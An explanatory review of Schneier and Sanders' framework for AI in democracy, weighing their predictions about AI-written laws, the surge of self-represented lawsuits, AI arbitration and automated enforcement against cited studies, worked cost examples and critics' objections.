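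Schneier, Adkins and Evron did part of this by identifying the habit 13 months before Anthropic changed its policy, when they wrote that people had "long taken it for granted" that there was time to patch. So the test can work in advance when somebody knows which assumption to watch. It will be harder to apply to propaganda, where the assumption is roughly that most people who write to officials are real, and nobody knows how many fake letters it takes before officials stop reading the genuine ones.

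### Who gains power

Someone can correctly predict that an activity will change in kind without knowing whether the change is welcome. In the 2024 talk, Schneier added questions to help judge that, starting with whether a change will "distribute or consolidate power". He also asked whether people will be more or less personally involved in democracy, what would make them trust the AI, what a bad actor could do by subverting it, and how security technologists can help.

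In trading, the question about power has a fairly clear answer. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses in the London races, so a change that rewarded speed favoured the few firms that could afford to be fastest.

Schneier and Sanders think this danger is general because AI magnifies its users' power unequally. In his interview with Jacobsen, Sanders compared colleagues in Massachusetts, who use AI to help groups agree on policy proposals, with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use it for a "comprehensive legislative plan" covering local and federal law. Sanders said he can't use ChatGPT to do that, however good the next version is. The ruler already has the authority, and AI multiplies it. If AI made everyone ten times as effective, a person with 1 unit of power would have 10 and an organisation with 1,000 would have 10,000, so the gap between them would be ten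 times as wide even though the ratio stayed the same.

Schneier generally wants AI to distribute power, but his writing on security shows why that isn't always good. In his July 2026 Schneier on Security essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, he argues that AI lets people do things they have no skill in. Breaking into a computer network once took years of learning, and he thinks that long training, in hacking as in medicine, also taught most people some restraint. AI can now distribute this power to people without the training, who may use it to steal data or destroy systems. Whether distributing power is good therefore also depends on what the power is for and whether anyone can stop its misuse.

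Schneier's latest answer, in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), puts less weight on the technology. He writes that whether AI supports or diminishes human agency depends partly on what it can do, but "mostly on the economic system in which it is embedded". For example, the service bot has the same speed and scale whether the company uses the saved hours to shorten the queue or to lay off the people who used to answer customers. Schneier thinks large technology companies now make most of the choices, and proposes making them liable for harm, breaking up monopolies and building publicly owned AI.

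## What the framework predicts for lawmaking, courts and enforcement

Schneier ended his 2024 talk with one prediction for each dimension. He predicted that the sophistication of AI will let legislatures write more detailed laws, which will take power from the executive. AI lawyers working at scale will make litigation affordable, and lawsuits will multiply. The speed of AI rulings will change how people settle disputes, and the scope of AI enforcement will stop even the rich and powerful from evading certain laws. The prediction about lawsuits has by far the best evidence.

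### Sophistication and the power to make law

In June 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and Rosário revealed the chatbot's role only after it had become law, according to Unbias the News. The case shows that a legislature will pass a law written by AI, but this was a simple local ordinance, and Schneier's prediction concerns laws too complex for people to write unaided.

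Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, explain how more complex laws would shift power from agencies to legislatures. A legislature can order an agency to set safe limits for pollutants, or it can write 400 limits into the law itself, which leaves the agency fewer decisions to make. Few legislatures have the staff to write such detailed laws, but AI could do much of the work. Sanders and Schneier also see growing demand for detail. They cite research on US laws from 1993 to 2014 that found significant laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. In 2024, the Supreme Court also overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies wide power to fill gaps in the law. These developments are evidence that legislators want detailed laws, but they don't show that AI has helped write any.

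Legislatures have so far used AI more for reading and research than for writing intricate laws. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested it on explanatory notes (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, used it to compare how states protect the data they hold, and then introduced a bill based on California's law (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). Vermont legislators have no paid staff, and Sanders and Schneier note that poorly resourced legislatures borrow the most text from lobbyists and other states. AI may therefore make more difference to such legislatures than to Congress.

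AI has given Congress's professional drafters more work. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel is swamped with AI-generated bills full of errors, according to a Politico report that Moon (2026) summarises in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. The office's lawyers say that fixing such a bill takes longer than drafting one (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). The bottleneck has moved from writing to checking, as it did for the volunteers who repair software flaws.

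The executive can use AI too. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and its general counsel told colleagues that "we don't even need a very good rule", as ProPublica reported in January 2026. The Treasury has a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In the United Arab Emirates, a cabinet unit coordinates the use of AI to write and amend laws (The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025)). A detailed statute still binds an agency, no matter how many rules the agency can write. But AI doesn't provide the votes Congress needs to pass every detail in both chambers.

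Diab objects that legislators often leave a provision vague on purpose, to reach a compromise and let the courts settle its meaning later. Suppose one party wants landlords to give tenants 30 days' notice and the other wants 90. Both might vote for "reasonable notice", but a precise number would lose one party's support. Better drafting can't resolve that disagreement. Sanders and Schneier concede that Congress has strong political incentives to be vague, but they think that polarisation, lobbyists and the courts are pushing it to write more detailed laws. Their prediction is most plausible when one party firmly controls the legislature and faces a hostile executive, because that party has both the votes to pass detailed laws and a reason to want them.

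### Scale and the flood of lawsuits

Cheap lawyering should multiply lawsuits by making smaller claims worth bringing. Someone who cares only about money should sue if the chance of winning times the award is greater than the cost. With a 10% chance of winning and a cost of $5,000, only claims above $50,000 are worth bringing. If AI cuts the cost to $50, that threshold falls to $500.

The lower cost also changes what a defendant can infer from a lawsuit. If a suit costs $5,000 to bring, the company being sued can infer that the plaintiff expects to gain at least that much, so it has reason to take the claim seriously. A suit that costs $50 gives the company almost no such information. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders compare this to birthday greetings, which meant less once Facebook began reminding everyone of their friends' birthdays.

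*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) includes the option of hiring a lawyer in its model. A person with a claim worth v can pay a lawyer p and win with probability L, represent themselves by spending d on drafting and win with a lower probability S, or drop the claim. Self-representation is best when v is between d/S and (p − d)/(L − S).

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 40% of the time, while people without one win 10% of the time. If drafting their own filings costs people $5,000, only claims above $25,000 are worth bringing, and people do better hiring a lawyer for all of them. If drafting costs $50, people do better representing themselves for any claim between $500 and about $33,000. Most of that range is below $25,000, where the claims are new lawsuits that people would not have brought when drafting cost $5,000. People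 with larger claims would have sued anyway, with a lawyer.

Something similar has happened in US federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, that share reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases reached 41,490, up from an earlier average of about 23,200 a year. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, so most of the extra cases seem to be new ones. The increase was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where preparing a case mostly involves explaining the facts clearly, and nearly absent in patent and securities cases. People without lawyers had filed another 29,323 lawsuits in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

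How much AI contributed to the rise is less certain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt, since people who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. It also notes that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases. Debt doesn't explain the pattern well, because people sued by creditors are defendants, and Shah and Levy found that the number of defendants without lawyers fell while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers almost doubled. The enforcement cuts may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but the rise was already clear in 2024.

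Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. The share of ordinary cases with a self-represented party rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. The comparison rules out causes that affected both groups equally, such as a change in how a court handles cases, but not causes that affected only people outside prison.

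Researchers have also looked for signs of AI drafting in the complaints, but this evidence is less reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings with invented citations, in which somebody had almost certainly used AI. With this calibration, more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting.

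More people are getting into court, but there is little sign that more of them are winning. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than other complaints by people without lawyers, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The people who filed them were also more often first-time plaintiffs, so AI drafting may not explain the higher dismissal rate. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. With a 4% chance of winning, it is still worth spending $50 on a claim above $1,250.

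Schneier predicted "orders of magnitude more lawsuits", enough to overwhelm the courts. In Shah and Levy's data, total civil filings in 2025 were about 14% above their earlier average and cases took no longer to finish, which is a change in degree. The strain shows in the number of docket entries, each a motion, response, order or hearing that takes up somebody's time. Self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first six months than before AI. In Canada, an appeal judge has warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). State courts, which hear more than 90% of US civil cases and charge lower fees, may be under more pressure than federal courts.

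*Rewiring Democracy* also gives a reason to expect fewer lawsuits. If AI can simulate judges and juries well, both sides will have a better idea of who would win, and they may settle earlier or never go to court. So far, filings have risen instead. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23% of the self-represented cases that closed within six months, but this change is small and could have another cause. A defendant may pay $1,000 to end even a weak lawsuit that cost $50 to bring, because answering it may still cost $5,000.

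Schneier and Sanders suggest heavier penalties for frivolous lawsuits, or court fees that rise as someone files more of them. Rising fees would restore some of the old signal but would do little about the first-time plaintiffs in Cohen-Sasson's data. A flat fee affects everyone, and it keeps out poor people with good cases. The federal fee of $405 already brings the cost of filing a $50 draft to $455, which raises the smallest worthwhile claim in the first example from $500 to $4,550. The research repository arXiv limits quantity instead, and since October 2026 has accepted only two papers a month from each submitter.

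### Speed and the end of settlement

Federal courts can't easily use AI to keep up with the cases people bring with it. Shah and Levy note that current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so it has helped people bring cases faster without helping judges decide them faster. Schneier expects fast rulings to come first in private arbitration, where the parties to a contract agree in advance who will settle their disputes. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no live testimony, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. This cautious start is far from what the book describes, where business partners get rulings in seconds, a dozen times a week.

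A quick, cheap ruling would remove much of the reason to settle. Suppose two partners disagree over $10,000, each side has an even chance of winning, and each would spend $3,000 on lawyers. The partner with the claim can expect $5,000 minus costs, or $2,000. The other can expect to lose $5,000 plus costs, or $8,000. Any settlement between $2,000 and $8,000 is better for both than going to court. If an AI ruling costs each of them $10, that range shrinks to $4,990 to $5,010.

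A little optimism is then enough to prevent a deal. If each partner believes they have a 60% chance of winning, the claimant won't accept less than $5,990 and the other won't pay more than $4,010. With the expensive lawyers, the same partners would still settle for between $3,000 and $7,000. Schneier asks whether people with instant rulings would forget how to resolve disagreements themselves, and by this arithmetic they'd have less reason to try. But if the AI were so predictable that both partners knew the result beforehand, they could settle on that figure without asking for a ruling.

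*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* objects that whoever trains the arbitrator would decide who wins. Schneier and Sanders partly agree, writing that companies selling AI arbitration would have "the same incentives to favor powerful entities" as existing ones. Schneier and Sanders would let the loser appeal to a human, but appeals could bring back the old bottleneck. If cheap rulings increase disputes from 500 to 10,000 and a tenth of the losers appeal, human arbitrators will have 1,000 cases instead of 500. Charging for appeals would reduce their number but favour the richer side.

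### Scope and laws that nobody can evade

Many companies ignore regulations because agencies have too few inspectors to catch them. In the talk on Schneier on Security, Schneier imagines AI monitoring cameras in every slaughterhouse for animal cruelty and in every warehouse for labour law violations. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by breaking a rule that carries a $5 million fine. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is $250,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. At 95%, the expected fine is $4.75 million, which is more than the company saves.

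Guaranteed detection has less effect when fines are small. If the fine is $500,000, the company can pay it every year and still come out $500,000 ahead. The fine then works like a fee that only rich offenders can afford.

Detection also matters little if a government doesn't want to enforce the law. Schneier says enforcement lacks time, resources and willpower, and AI can supply only the first two. Georgetown Law notes that by October 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. Better detection would not have prevented this, because the bureau had already found those cases.

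People with good advisers can also avoid a law without breaking it. Estonia recently lost about €2 million a month in tax because a mistake in its legislation let online casinos avoid paying. Perfect enforcement would not have recovered the money. An AI tool built by a member of the public found the mistake, and the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to check bills with AI, as Stokel-Walker reports. Checking bills this way may do more than cameras to stop the rich and powerful from avoiding the law.

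Enforcement that covers everyone can falsely accuse many people even when its error rate is low. If a system checks 10 million people and wrongly accuses 1% of them, it makes 100,000 false accusations. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which *Rewiring Democracy* discusses, used simple automation, not AI, and sent mistaken repayment demands to hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed on benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year. The government left it to that person to prove otherwise. In 2023, a royal commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

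In *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), a Democracy Works podcast interview, Schneier proposes a safer way to start, with an AI that can approve benefit claims but not deny them. It would approve the easy cases and leave the rest to people, so its only possible mistake would be to pay someone who didn't qualify. Enforcement could follow the same principle, with AI allowed to clear people but not accuse them. That would protect the innocent and give inspectors more time, but it would give up some of the scope that the prediction depends on.

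### Objections to the premise

The forecast about lawsuits depends only on the filing rule, but other parts of the book depend on the premise that democracy is an information system. One is the suggestion that a personal AI could learn someone's political preferences and vote or negotiate for them. If Eubanks is right about how preferences form, such a proxy would leave out the discussions that change people's minds. A resident might go to a meeting to oppose a homeless shelter, hear from people who need it, and end up supporting it. An AI trained on the resident's earlier opinions would have voted against it. Eubanks adds that officials who carry out a policy also reshape it, and that more accurate information won't resolve conflicts between people whose interests really differ.

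Schneier answers some of this in interviews. He told Democracy Works that democracy uses conflict to solve problems, so he doesn't expect disagreement to disappear. But he compared democracy to a market in which people pursue their own interests, which still treats preferences as something people bring with them. He came closer to Eubanks on the podcast Keen On America, where he argued that democracy is the process of deciding and not just the outcome, and that an AI government would be dystopian even if it made perfect decisions. That view is hard to reconcile with millions of AI proxies negotiating policy, unless people take part often enough to keep changing their minds.

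Sanders offers a more promising model from Japan. Takahiro Anno, who won a seat in the national legislature, built a chatbot that answers voters' questions about his platform and asks what they would change. It turns their suggestions into edits, and Anno decides which to accept. Voters can learn about the platform before they give an opinion, though they still talk to a chatbot rather than to each other.

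Diab's main objection is that friction, such as a long public debate or a constitutional lawsuit, is often a sign of a healthy democracy. A delay in paying a disability benefit and a long argument about where to build a prison both look like bottlenecks in an information system. The delay helps nobody, but the argument may produce a better decision, or at least one that the losers can accept. On courts, Schneier and Sanders argue that people want consistent reasons for a judgment and that AI can provide them. Diab replies that people accept a verdict partly because other people reached it, using moral judgment. If so, an AI judge could be as accurate as human judges and still lose the public's trust.

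*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* asks what the point is of doing more, faster, if the results are no better. Schneier's usual answer to doubts about AI's reliability is "compared to what?" Human officials also make mistakes, so he suggests running an AI alongside them and comparing the results before giving it any authority. This is a good test, but it requires the evidence of performance that the review found missing from the book.
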